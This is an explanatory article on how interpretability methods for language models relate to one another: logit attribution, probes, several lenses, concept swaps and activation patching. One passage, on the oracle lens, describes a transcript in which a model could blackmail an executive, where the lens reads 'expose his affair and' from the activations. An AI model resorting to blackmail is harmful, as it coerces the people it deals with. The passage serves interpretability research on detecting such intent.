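# How interpretability methods for language models relate to one another, and what they leave unexplained

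## How a language model computes, and the two questions asked of it

Interpretability research studies how a neural network's internal computations produce its outputs. A generative language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Software then picks one piece, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, determines the steps of this computation by adjusting billions of numbers, called the model's weights, until the predictions are good. Anyone who has the weights can record every intermediate number the model computes on a given text, but these numbers come without labels for what they represent.

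Since the mid-2010s, researchers have built many methods for interpreting these numbers. Some perform nearly the same arithmetic under different names, and some that look alike are used to answer different questions. Telling them apart requires a fairly exact understanding of what happens inside the model.

### From a token to a prediction

Nearly all current language models are decoder-only transformers, which compute each position in the text using only that position and earlier ones. The model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The text "Paris is in" has three tokens. For each one, the model looks up a row of numbers in a table called the embedding matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. Each row is a vector, an ordered list of numbers. According to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), these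 vectors have hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

The model is a stack of layers, each with an attention block followed by an MLP block (also called a feed-forward block). Each block computes an update from the current vector at "in" and adds it to that vector. Elhage and colleagues call this running total the residual stream. Its value at one layer and one token position is an activation, or hidden state.

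Attention is the only place where information moves between positions. An attention block contains several heads that work in parallel. At "in", a head multiplies the local stream by one matrix to get a query, and multiplies the stream at each position so far by another matrix to get keys. The dot product of the query with a key (multiply matching entries, then add up) gives that position a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head then averages the streams with those weights, passes the average through two more matrices, and adds the result to the stream at "in":

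head output at position i = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · xⱼ W_V W_O

In this formula, xⱼ is the stream at position j and Aᵢⱼ is the weight that position i gives it. Elhage and colleagues point out that the formula has two separate parts. A determines where the information comes from, and the product W_V W_O determines what the head copies and in what form. For the text "Paris is in", a useful head would give "Paris" a large weight and copy information about the city's country to the last position.

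The MLP block processes each position separately. Each neuron takes the dot product of the stream with its input weights and applies a nonlinear function to get its activation value. This value scales the neuron's fixed output vector, and the block adds the sum of these scaled vectors to the stream.

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one column per vocabulary token, turns the stream at "in" into one score per token, called a logit. A softmax then converts the logits into probabilities. If training went well, "France" has one of the highest probabilities.

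The model normalises the stream before each block and again before the unembedding, which causes problems discussed later. It subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation and rescales each entry by a learned amount. Many newer models skip the subtraction and divide by the root mean square instead.

### The logits as a sum

Every block only adds to the stream, so the final stream equals the original embedding plus the output of every head and every MLP. Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same answer as multiplying each part and adding up afterwards. Leaving the normalisation aside for a moment, this gives the decomposition that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, use throughout:

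logits = e W_U + Σ (head output) W_U + Σ (MLP output) W_U

with e the embedding of the current token. Each term is itself a full list of scores over the vocabulary. The term e W_U is all that a model with no layers would have, and such a model can at best learn which token tends to follow which. Elhage and colleagues give the example of "Obama" after "Barack".

Direct logit attribution means reading one term of this sum. For a component c with output f_c and a token w with unembedding column u_w, the attribution is the dot product f_c · u_w. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so a single logit has no absolute meaning. Researchers therefore usually compare two tokens, as in f_c · (u_France − u_Italy). An MLP's term can be split further by neuron, and an attention head's term by the positions it attends to.

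A single term can be quite easy to interpret. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) applied the method to a model that places digits in a puzzle grid. When a column already contained a digit, one head lowered that digit's logit for every cell in the column, in line with the puzzle's rule that a digit cannot repeat in a column. The head also slightly raised the digit's logit in neighbouring columns.

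*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) splits the output of whole models into contributions from their components. Each prompt gives twelve sentences with arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", followed by one more sentence for the model to label. In Qwen3-4B, a 36-layer model, the log-probability of the right label exceeded that of the wrong one by 0.68 nats (units of the natural logarithm), making the right label about twice as likely. Attention in the last six layers contributed 0.66 nats of this margin and attention in layers 21 to 29 another 0.14, while the late MLPs reduced it by 0.11. The contributions of all components added up to the model's actual margin with a mean error of 0.045 nats.

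Gao and Gao get this agreement with the final normalisation included. They compute the root mean square of the final stream on the actual run and divide every term by it. This accounts for that run exactly, but it doesn't show what would happen if a component were removed, because removing it would change the root mean square.

A component's attribution can differ from the effect of removing it. Suppose the final stream is (3, 4), the normalisation divides it by its length, 5, and the token's unembedding column is (1, 1). The logit is 7/5 = 1.4, and a component that added (3, 0) accounts for 3/5 = 0.6 of it. Without that component, the stream is (0, 4), its length is 4, and the logit is 4/4 = 1. Removing the component therefore lowers the logit by 0.4, less than its attribution of 0.6, because the normalisation now divides by 4 instead of 5.

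In real models the discrepancy is large. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compared the two quantities for every attention head of GPT-2 Small on 1,000 text sequences. The average difference was 49% of the average size of the true direct effect (confidence interval 30% to 66%). They then removed the normalisation layers one by one, fine-tuning the model after each removal, and the difference fell to zero. Removing the layers reduced the GPT-2 models' accuracy only slightly, but state-of-the-art models are still trained with normalisation. In those models, direct logit attribution gives a component's exact share of the total but only roughly predicts what removing that component would do.

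A more basic limit is that the sum credits the component that last wrote information into the stream, even if that information came from an earlier component. In Qwen3-4B, Gao and Gao reversed the correct answer by changing the classes in the prompt, which moved the margin by −1.33 nats. Heads in layers 21 to 29 collect the matching labels from earlier in the prompt, but they accounted for only 0.36 nats of the change. Heads in the last six layers, many of which pass on what the earlier heads collected, accounted for 1.12 nats. In a separate experiment with six demonstrations, replacing the outputs of just twenty of the collecting heads with outputs from the reversed prompt produced 60% of the change. Gao and Gao conclude that the decomposition is an accounting identity and does not test whether an explanation is faithful to the computation.

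Heads and neurons may not be the right parts to sum over. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that networks do not divide naturally into their architectural components, since single neurons and heads often respond to several unrelated things.

Some of the newest models have also changed the sum itself. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models, describes several parallel residual streams, stacked in a matrix X, with the update

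X_next = B X + C F(A X)

The matrix A combines the streams into one input for the layer F, C spreads the layer's output back over the streams, and B mixes the streams with one another. All three matrices depend on the input. Unrolling the update still yields a sum over layers, but each layer's output is multiplied by the mixing matrices of all later layers. An analyst would have to record those matrices and hold them fixed, much as Gao and Gao do with the normalisation.

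Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) trained a 781-million-parameter model of this type with four streams. They warn in *Ablate and Rescue* that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not carry over directly. Two of the model's streams held similar representations but were not interchangeable. After the researchers set both to zero, restoring one undid 82% of the damage to the model's predictions on average, and restoring the other undid 67%.

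Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model released in 2026, departs from the plain sum in another way. According to the explainer *Attention Residuals*, an ordinary transformer gives every earlier output a weight of 1, whereas Kimi K3 learns the weights. *Depth Memory* (2026) writes the input to layer l as Σᵢ αₗᵢ vᵢ, where vᵢ is an earlier layer's output and the weights αₗᵢ come from a softmax over depth. A component's direct contribution therefore depends on both its output and these weights, which can differ from token to token.

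### Gradients and first-order approximations

A map is linear if its value for x + y is its value for x plus its value for y, and scaling the input scales the output by the same factor. Multiplication by a matrix is linear, which is why the logits can be split into a sum of terms. The activation function in a neuron, the softmax in attention and the division in the normalisation are not linear, so their outputs cannot be split in the same way.

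For nonlinear functions researchers fall back on slopes. The derivative of an output with respect to one number says how fast the output changes when that number changes by a tiny amount. The gradient collects these derivatives for every entry of a vector. When the output is a vector too, the full table of derivatives is the Jacobian. A first-order approximation treats the slope as constant:

f(x + Δ) ≈ f(x) + gradient · Δ

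The function f(z) = z² has slope 6 at z = 3. The linear approximation at that point gives 9.6 for z = 3.1, where the true value is 9.61, and 21 for z = 5, where the true value is 25. The approximation is accurate for small steps but may not be for large ones, and replacing an activation with one from another text is often a large step.

Many attribution methods multiply a gradient by an activation. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) explains that the gradient approximates how sensitive the target is to the source, and that multiplying it by the strength of the source gives a measure of overall influence. An ordinary gradient combines the direct route from source to target with every indirect route through other components. The paper's method isolates the direct route by controlling how gradients flow backwards through the network.

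Direct logit attribution is a case of this product. If the normalisation's divisor is held fixed, the direct path from a component's output to a logit is linear, so the first-order approximation is exact. The gradient along that path is the token's unembedding column, rescaled by the normalisation. Multiplying this gradient by the component's output gives that component's term in the sum.

Gradients are most misleading where a function is flat. There, a large change in an input may have produced the current output, even though a further small change would not affect it. Ferrando and colleagues list this problem, called gradient saturation, among the known weaknesses of gradient methods.

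### Locating and decoding

Ferrando and colleagues sort the interpretability methods of their time by two questions. The first is which inputs or components are responsible for a particular prediction. They call this localisation, and its methods include direct logit attribution, gradient methods, activation patching (replacing an activation with its value from another input and measuring the change in output) and the search for circuits, the subsets of components that together produce a behaviour. The second question is what information a representation contains. Methods for decoding it include probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property from activations, and sparse autoencoders, which rebuild activations from a large dictionary of learned directions.

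Ferrando and colleagues use grammatical gender to illustrate how the questions fit together. A model might use a noun's gender to work out which noun a pronoun refers to. Localisation would find the components that matter for the choice of pronoun, and decoding would establish whether those components encode gender. If a probe predicts gender from the activations with high accuracy, the two are correlated, but the model may not use that information for its predictions. Ferrando and colleagues take this point from several earlier studies of probing.

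The division describes the literature of early 2024 well, but some methods never belonged to only one side. Ferrando and colleagues put direct logit attribution under localisation and the logit lens under decoding, although the two use the same arithmetic. The logit lens multiplies a whole mid-layer stream by the unembedding matrix, and *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes direct logit attribution as an extension of it that examines single components. The primer also covers two methods that combine localisation and decoding. Patchscopes is a framework that decodes an activation by intervention, the typical tool of localisation. It inserts the activation into a different prompt and reads off what the model then produces. Sparse feature circuits localise by first decoding activations into features, meaning properties that the model represents, and then tracing which features drive a prediction.

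Later work has mixed the two further. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) splits each term of direct logit attribution into features with readable meanings. In one example, the final layer contributed 0.7 logits to the model's preference between candidate tokens. Features for verifying and checking contributed 3.5 logits at that layer, but other features, including ones for "assume" and related verbs, cancelled most of this. Localisation without decoding would have shown only the small net contribution. *MicroLens* (2026) combines both steps in one viewer, where a researcher can read the residual stream at any layer and position and edit it to test whether the reading matters for the output.

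Other surveys divide the field differently. Sharkey and colleagues separate reverse engineering, which starts from a network's parts and looks for their roles, from concept-based work, which starts from a human concept and looks for the parts that correspond to it. This scheme puts probes and sparse autoencoders in different groups, though Ferrando and colleagues class both as decoding. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) pairs locating with steering, which means changing what the model does.

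None of these schemes establishes what a given method measures, and a method's formula is a better guide than the heading a survey puts it under. The two questions still differ, because a representation can contain information that has no effect on the output. In that case, a method that detects the information will disagree with one that measures its effect, though neither is wrong.

### A toy network

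A network small enough to compute by hand makes such disagreements easy to check. Its hidden state is a pair of numbers (a, b), and its output is

y = 2 · ReLU(a − 1)

where ReLU returns its argument if that is positive and zero otherwise. The data contain two inputs, (0, 0) and (3, 3), and the hidden state is simply the input. The pair plays the part of an activation in a language model, and y plays the part of a logit.

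In the data, b always equals a, so b is enough to identify which of the two inputs the network received, but the output formula does not contain b. The function bends at a = 1, between the two data points, so its slope is different at each. A hidden state such as (3, 0) never occurs in the data, but a researcher can still put it into the network and compute y.

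## What can be read from a hidden state

In the toy network, anyone who sees b can tell which of the two inputs the network received. Information is decodable from a hidden state if some function, chosen from a family fixed in advance, predicts it from that state on fresh examples better than anyone could without the state. If the family included every possible function, the embeddings of the whole text would do at least as well as any later layer, because the model computes its hidden states from the text. The result would then reveal little about the model. Researchers therefore mostly use linear functions, to test whether the model has put a property into a form that a single weighted sum can pick out. The model's own neurons also take their input from the stream as weighted sums.

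### Probes and control tasks

A linear probe computes a score w · h + c from an activation h. To build one, a researcher collects activations from texts with known labels, such as Spanish and not Spanish, and fits w and c so that the score separates the two groups. A simpler method sets w to the mean activation of one group minus the mean of the other. If the probe is accurate on new texts, the property is linearly decodable.

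However, a probe can learn a task by itself. If activations have d entries, a linear probe can fit any yes-or-no labels on d + 1 examples, unless the examples are specially aligned. With 4,096-entry activations, it can therefore fit random labels on 4,097 examples without error. Testing on new examples exposes this kind of memorisation but not a subtler kind. Suppose a probe is trained to tell nouns from verbs. If the activation merely identifies the word "table", the probe can store the fact that "table" is a noun. It will then be right about every new sentence containing "table", whether or not the model represents nouns as such.

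John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to measure this effect. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, kept that label wherever the word occurred, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The model cannot have represented labels the researchers made up, so any accuracy above chance comes from the probe memorising them. The gap between accuracy on the real task and on the control task is the probe's selectivity. A probe that scores 97% on the real task is weak evidence about the model if it scores 92% on the control task, and much stronger evidence if it scores 60%.

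A control task cannot show that the model uses the property, because a probe on b in the toy network would pass any such check. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, give this limitation as one reason to look beyond probes, and add that each probe measures only the concept its builder thought of.

### Lenses as banks of probes

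A lens avoids the need for labels by using the model's own vocabulary. It maps a mid-layer activation to a score for every token. The three main lenses share one formula, written here with activations as columns, so that W_U stands on the left and has one row per token:

readout(h) = softmax(W_U norm(M h + c))

If we ignore c and the normalisation, a token's score is the dot product of h with that token's row of W_U M. A lens is therefore a set of linear probes, one per token, and lenses differ in how they obtain M and c.

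The logit lens sets M to the identity matrix and c to zero. In effect, it treats the remaining layers as if they added nothing. The tuned lens fits M and c for each layer on sample text, so that the readout matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. That makes it a regression from the middle of the model to its output. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and his colleagues at Anthropic introduced in July 2026, sets c to zero and uses an average of derivatives:

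J = E[∂h_final / ∂h_layer], with readout softmax(W_U norm(J h))

The average covers a thousand prompts of 128 tokens each, every position where one could slightly change the activation, and every position that change could affect, from the same position onward. A token scores high if the activation would, on average across contexts, make the model more likely to produce it now or later. Computing J takes many backward passes, but only once per model, and reading an activation then takes one matrix multiplication per layer.

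*J-Space* (2026), a tutorial, compares the logit lens and the Jacobian lens on Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers. The prompt is "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the lower layers, the logit lens gives generic continuations such as "been" and "not". "Spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first from layer 22 to 24, before words for body parts replace it.

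Gurnee and colleagues systematically compared the lenses on six sets of prompts. In each prompt, the model has to work out a known concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. They counted how often each lens ranked that concept near the top at any layer. The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets, and the tuned lens did worse than the other two. The Jacobian lens's lead over the logit lens was small on two-hop factual questions and large on rhymes, misspellings and prompts in other languages.

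Most of the lens's lead over the logit lens on these tests comes from counting effects on later tokens, according to *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (Nanda, 2026). Anthropic invited the review from Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. He notes that versions of the lens restricted to the current token beat the logit lens only mildly. For example, in "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a model already looks up basketball at "Jordan", where the next word is "plays". A lens aimed at the next word is unlikely to show "basketball" there.

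The advantage may not extend to small, old models. In *J-Lens*, a failed replication on GPT-2, the Jacobian lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers, and increasing the data from 30 to 150 sequences made almost no difference. Too little data is unlikely to be the cause, since Gurnee and colleagues found that ten prompts were enough to beat the other lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also found that the Jacobian lens predicts the model's next token worse than either of the other lenses, so its poor ranking of the final answer is not surprising. But *J-Lens* also reports that the Jacobian lens lost on a task it should win according to the theory behind it, and that result remains unexplained.

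### Why a regression and a derivative disagree

A lens built on the model's effects predicts the model's output less accurately than one built on correlations. The toy network shows how this can happen.

The network y = 2 · ReLU(a − 1) takes two numbers, a and b, but ignores b. Its output is 0 at the input (0, 0) and 4 at (3, 3). A regression of y on b alone still predicts both outputs perfectly, with slope 4/3. The derivative with respect to b is 0 at both inputs, while the derivative with respect to a is 0 at the first, where the ReLU is flat, and 2 at the second. The averaged derivative is therefore 1 for a and 0 for b, so it correctly excludes b.

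Regressing on a and b together would not help. Any two coefficients that add up to 4/3 fit the data exactly, and the usual tie-break, which prefers small coefficients, gives 2/3 to each. When a and b always move together, the data cannot show which of them matters, but a derivative can, because it changes one while holding the other fixed.

However, the derivative is worse at prediction. At (3, 3) the averaged slopes give 1 · 3 + 0 · 3 = 3, but the true output is 4. The derivative can also miss a real cause. If both inputs had a below 1, the average slope for a would be zero too, even though a larger a would change the output. The average is also zero if a direction raises a logit in half of all contexts and lowers it by the same amount in the other half.

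Under special conditions the two approaches agree. Stein's lemma, a result in statistics, holds for a smooth function g of a Gaussian vector x with mean μ and covariance Σ:

E[∇g(x)] = Σ⁻¹ E[g(x)(x − μ)]

The left side is an averaged derivative, and the right side is the least-squares regression of g on x. In the toy network, Σ has no inverse because a and b are equal throughout the data. Language models also violate the conditions because, as Gurnee and colleagues note, activations are not Gaussian and the output depends on more than one activation. Later layers use information from other positions, and where that information is correlated with the current activation, a regression attributes its effect to the current activation.

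As a result, the tuned lens skips ahead to the final answer. On a question that requires identifying the planet Mars to reach the answer "red", the Jacobian lens gives "color", then "Mars", then "red" as depth increases, while the tuned lens gives "red" from 38% of the model's depth onward. In the first third of the model, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens in prediction comes almost entirely from the constant c, which is the same for every input and improves the score by favoring common tokens.

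Nanda explains the difference by the further computation that later layers do. A regression captures what the final layer will contain when a concept is present in a middle layer, including everything later layers derive from it. An infinitesimal nudge is too small to trigger those further steps. This explanation is incomplete, because on the Mars prompt a nudge toward "Mars" may well raise "red". Averaging over unrelated text removes that prompt-specific effect and leaves the general effect of "Mars", which is to make the model more likely to output "Mars".

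### Swapping an intermediate concept

A readout that contains "spider" is persuasive partly because the reader already expects it. To test whether the model uses the concept, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged it for another. Let V be the matrix whose two columns are the lens directions for "spider" and "ant". They computed the amounts c of each direction in the activation, using the pseudoinverse V⁺ because the directions are not perpendicular, and then swapped the two amounts:

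c = V⁺h, and h_new = h + V(swap(c) − c)

Swapping the "spider" and "ant" components of an activation turns 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" into 1 and 5, and leaves everything outside those two directions unchanged. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", this changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6. In a rhyming couplet, the lens gave "fight" as the planned last word before the model had written the line. After a swap to "light", the model wrote "morning light" instead of "coming fight", so the planned rhyme had also affected the word before it.

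Across 50 two-hop questions, swapping the unstated middle step made the matching new answer the model's top choice in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the concepts took effect earlier than swapping the answers directly, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This is evidence against the possibility that the "spider" direction simply contains some of the direction for "8", because both swaps should then work at the same depth. Nanda accepts this argument, but reports that the two swaps worked about equally well on some prompts in his replication on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B.

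Whether a swap succeeds depends heavily on the kind of concept. To test reuse, the researchers swapped one concept for another, such as France for China, and asked for the capital, the language or the continent. The right new answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Failures were concentrated where the original concept had scored low in the lens before the swap. The model may compute with small numbers in some other way, or it may represent them in directions that do not match the number tokens.

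### A small verbalizable set, and its critics

Gurnee and colleagues argue from these experiments that a small part of an activation carries most of what the model can report and reason with. This part lies in what they call the J-space, which contains all activations that one can build by adding positive amounts of a few lens directions, usually no more than 25. In the layers they studied, this part accounted for at most 10% of an activation's variance, beyond what random directions would explain.

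Their best evidence uses probes built without the lens. For each unspoken middle step in 90 two-hop questions, they averaged the activations over prompts implying that step and subtracted the mean over all steps. They split the resulting direction into its J-space part, which held roughly 10–15% of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping the J-space part redirected the answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they swapped the remainder while holding the concept's J-space coordinates at their original values, the success rate fell to 6%.

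Other experiments separate what the lens detects from what the model uses. Given a Spanish passage, the lens ranked "Spanish" highly whether the model had to name the language, name an author who wrote in it, or just continue the text. Replacing the Spanish concept with French changed the model's choice of author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the text in fluent Spanish. The concept was readable in every task but affected only some of them. The lens can also miss information the model uses. When continuing text with fixed-width lines, the model must track the current line's length to break it in the right place, but no number appeared in the readout until the model was asked for the count. An empty readout therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks the information or isn't using it.

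Nanda is persuaded that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results, and that both the logit lens and the Jacobian lens can read it. He is less sure that it has the detailed properties the paper describes. He doesn't see the Jacobian lens as the canonical way to read this memory, and probes and sparse autoencoders might recover the same contents. He expects the lens to help generate hypotheses about odd behaviour, but with many false positives.

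The paper's title refers to global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes at once. Anthropic published several invited responses together as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, call the result a landmark and list the parallels: limited capacity, broad connections to other components, and a role in deliberate rather than routine tasks. They also list differences, including that brain activity sustains itself through loops, which a transformer lacks within a single pass, and that 25 active concepts is far more than the three or four items human working memory holds.

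Dehaene and Naccache's first draft also asked for evidence of ignition, the all-or-none entry of a content into the workspace. In a later experiment, the Anthropic team fed the model blends of two country names. Early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, while layers from about 38% of the depth onward settled on one country or the other. The team also found that the 25 concepts overlap heavily, with only about six words from a list of unrelated words present in the readout at a time. Dehaene and Naccache take both findings as signs of limited capacity, though they are unsure whether the limits resemble human ones.

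A far more hostile critique, The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall*, objects that reportability is built into the mathematics, since the lens consists of derivatives of the output, and that a theory of consciousness based on reportability alone would be trivial. The first objection is right about the experiments on verbal report, and the Anthropic team says much the same: a lens defined by effects on output tokens should have some relation to what the model says. But the objection doesn't explain the two-hop results, because the definition of J doesn't guarantee that swapping "spider" for "ant" will change an 8 to a 6, and the number words show that such a swap can fail. The experiments remain evidence about how models store intermediate results even if the comparison with consciousness is wrong.

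### Repairs for the early layers

The Jacobian lens gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of a model's layers. Gurnee and colleagues could not tell whether those layers lack content the model could put into words, or whether an average derivative across so many layers is too crude to find it.

*R-Lens* supports the second explanation. The R-lens keeps the averaging but changes the backward pass, using rules from an attribution method called layerwise relevance propagation. These rules treat some nonlinear factors as constants. For example, the function z² has slope 6 at z = 3, so slope times input is 18, twice the true output of 9, because the derivative counts both factors of z · z. If one factor is held fixed at 3, the function becomes 3z, which has slope 3, and slope times input is 9. The R-lens makes changes of this kind in the normalisation and MLP blocks but leaves attention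 unchanged. The resulting directions come closer to measuring an activation's share of the present output than how the output would respond to a small change.

The repaired lens finds concepts at much earlier layers than the ordinary Jacobian lens. In "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", "Japan" appears on the word "sushi" at layer 2 with the repaired lens and layer 14 with the ordinary one. On "Verona", the repaired lens ranks "Italy" first around layer 5, while the ordinary lens places it below rank 1,000. The repair brought no gain on the smallest models tested and the largest gain on the biggest, the 284-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Flash. That model has several parallel residual streams, so its mixing matrices also had to be held constant.

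An earlier readout could still reflect only an association between words, so the researchers removed each lens's direction for the middle step on 30 two-hop questions and measured the loss of accuracy. Removing the R-lens direction lowered accuracy more on nearly all models, though two of the smaller ones were exceptions when the removal covered only the first half of the layers. The researchers also trained probes to tell ten concepts apart, and used the first layer where the probes were nearly perfect as a rough bound on how early any lens could succeed. The R-lens came much closer to this bound than the Jacobian lens did, and for landmarks it succeeded even earlier. Early layers do contain concepts that a linear readout can find, but these results don't show whether the model uses them there as flexibly as it does in the middle layers. The swaps that would test this have been done mainly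 with the original lens.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a further repair, the J++ lens. Some positions in the text contribute very noisy derivatives, and a plain average gives them the same weight as the rest. The J++ lens sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster, and combines them with learned weights:

J = Σₖ wₖ Jₖ

In practice, the weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readouts. The method also adopts the R-lens rules and filters out tokens that appear for no good reason. In preliminary results, it recovered intermediate concepts more reliably than either predecessor. It can replace the original lens directly because the result is still one matrix per layer. However, the learned weights make the lens less purely a measurement, because its directions now depend partly on someone's choice of what counts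 as a good readout.

### An exact matrix for one input

All these lenses give up accuracy on any particular text in return for one map that works on every text. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, makes the opposite trade. Golden holds constant the divisor in each normalisation, the nonlinear factor in each activation function, and also the attention weights, all at the values they take on one specific input. What remains is linear, so the model's final vector is a sum over the input tokens:

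y = Σᵢ Jᵢ xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the embedding of token i, and Jᵢ is what Golden calls a detached Jacobian. Across Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models, the sum reproduced the true output with a relative error of about one part in a million at standard numerical precision. The ordinary Jacobian at the same input did not. The method requires layers without added constants, as in many open models. The toy network has an added constant, the −1 inside the ReLU, so at (3, 3) slope times input gives 2 · 3 = 6 instead of the true output of 4.

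The matrices are valid only for that input, so each text needs its own. They can be wrong even for nearby inputs. In the z² example, the frozen function 3z is exact at 3, but at 3.1 it gives 9.3 instead of 9.61.

A single-prompt Jacobian describes how one text led to one prediction, while the averaged Jacobian estimates what an activation would dispose the model to say in other contexts. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Golden found that each Jᵢ had only a few strong input and output directions. The input directions matched words such as "bridge" and "Marin", and the output directions matched candidates such as "most", the word Llama 3.2 3B predicted. Gurnee and colleagues avoid the single-prompt version because it mixes a concept's general tendency to be put into words with the particular use the model is making of it.

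### Concepts that match no single word

Every lens so far has one direction per token, so it can identify only concepts that have their own token. "Blackmail" takes more than one token in Claude's vocabulary, and the Jacobian lens shows it as "black". An idea with no short name may appear only as weak scores on many tokens, or not appear in the readout.

The vocabulary limits what researchers can find with a lens. Nanda and his students noticed that Qwen's tokenizer includes whole Chinese phrases as single tokens, including one for "what does this mean". These tokens appeared in the lens on ambiguous sentences and, in preliminary tests, affected how the model resolved the ambiguity. A model with an English vocabulary might well represent the same thing, but a lens would have no single token for it.

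Gurnee and colleagues tried two extensions, one of which was the template lens. They listed about 12,700 words and had Claude write passages that lead up to each word without using it. They averaged the model's activations at the end of those passages, subtracted the overall mean, and multiplied by the inverse covariance. This is the right-hand side of Stein's lemma, so the template lens uses a regression to estimate an averaged derivative. It handles long words well. Swapping the direction for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the nationality in the model's answer from Russian to German, while swapping the first fragments of the two names did not. But the method requires someone to write the list of words and, like other regressions, it sometimes skips to the answer in early layers.

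Instead of using the list, the oracle lens trains one model to propose short phrases for an activation and a second to turn each phrase into a template direction. Training rewards the first model when a combination of those directions comes close to the original activation. On a transcript in which the model could blackmail an executive, the lens produced "expose his affair and" at an innocuous word in an email. On average, the phrases accounted for 31% of the variance of the activations, after rescaling to even out their directions. The lens resembles methods that train a model to describe activations in words, and it is still limited to what a phrase can express.

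Some evidence suggests that hidden states hold content that words can't describe. The Anthropic team measured how strongly the next MLP block amplifies different directions, since a shared working memory should have directions that many components respond to. In the first layers where the lens works well, the block amplified the directions of certain sparse autoencoder features even more than the lens's own. The team takes this as evidence that the lens only approximates the directions the model uses. A stronger test would be to find a direction without using the vocabulary, confirm that no token or short phrase describes it, and show that swapping it redirects the model's answers across many different questions as reliably as swapping France for China does. No one has yet reported such a case.

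## What a hidden state causes: patching and its approximations

Swapping "France" for "China" in a hidden state is a causal experiment, because the researcher changes one part of the computation and the rest of the model responds. The same idea defines what any component causes. On an input x, the effect of setting a component's activation a to a new value v is

effect = y(x, with a set to v) − y(x)

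where y is whatever output the researcher chose to measure. The definition leaves v open. Many disagreements between methods are really disagreements about v, and others arise because a method estimates this difference without running the changed model.

### Activation patching

Activation patching takes v from a run on another prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with factual recall. The clean prompt, "The Colosseum is in", should continue with "Rome", and the corrupted prompt, "The Louvre is in", with "Paris". The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the corrupted prompt and overwrites one activation, such as an MLP's output at the last token, with the saved clean value. All later layers then compute using the overwritten activation.

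The last step is to compare a metric between the patched run and the unpatched corrupted run. The metric is usually a logit difference, here the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". If this is −4 on the corrupted prompt and +4 on the clean one, a patch that brings it to 0 has closed half the gap. Repeating the procedure for every layer, head or neuron shows which ones affect the metric. A refinement called path patching sends the new value to only one chosen later component, which separates the patched component's direct effect on it from effects that pass through other components.

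Patching traces only the difference between the two prompts. With "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", it finds components that respond to which leader the prompt names. It misses components that detect that the answer must be a country, because they do the same thing on both prompts. Pairing the Colosseum prompt with its Italian translation would instead find the components that track language.

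### Ablation as a choice of counterfactual

Ablation does without a matched prompt. Zero ablation sets v to zero, mean ablation sets it to the component's average over a dataset, and resampling ablation takes it from a randomly chosen input. In the toy network y = 2 · ReLU(a − 1), with data (0, 0) and (3, 3), these give three different answers for a at the input (3, 3), where y is 4:

- Zero ablation gives y = 0, an effect of −4.
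- The mean of a is 1.5, so mean ablation gives y = 1, an effect of −3.
- Resampling draws 0 or 3 with equal probability, so y is 0 or 4 and the average effect is −2.

Each of the three numbers is correct for a different counterfactual. Zero ablation shows what happens if the component writes nothing, mean ablation what happens if it writes the same thing on every input, and resampling what happens if it writes what it would for another input. If a component always writes the same large vector and later layers have adapted to it, zero ablation may do great damage while mean ablation does none. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the mean slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for an activation. But the mean may also be a value that never occurs, like 1.5 here. Resampling uses values the component actually produces, though it can put them in a context where they would never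 appear.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these interventions on one scale. They take pairs of prompts with opposite answers. If m is the midpoint of the component's two activations and Δ is the partner's value minus the original value, a replacement v has the dose

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

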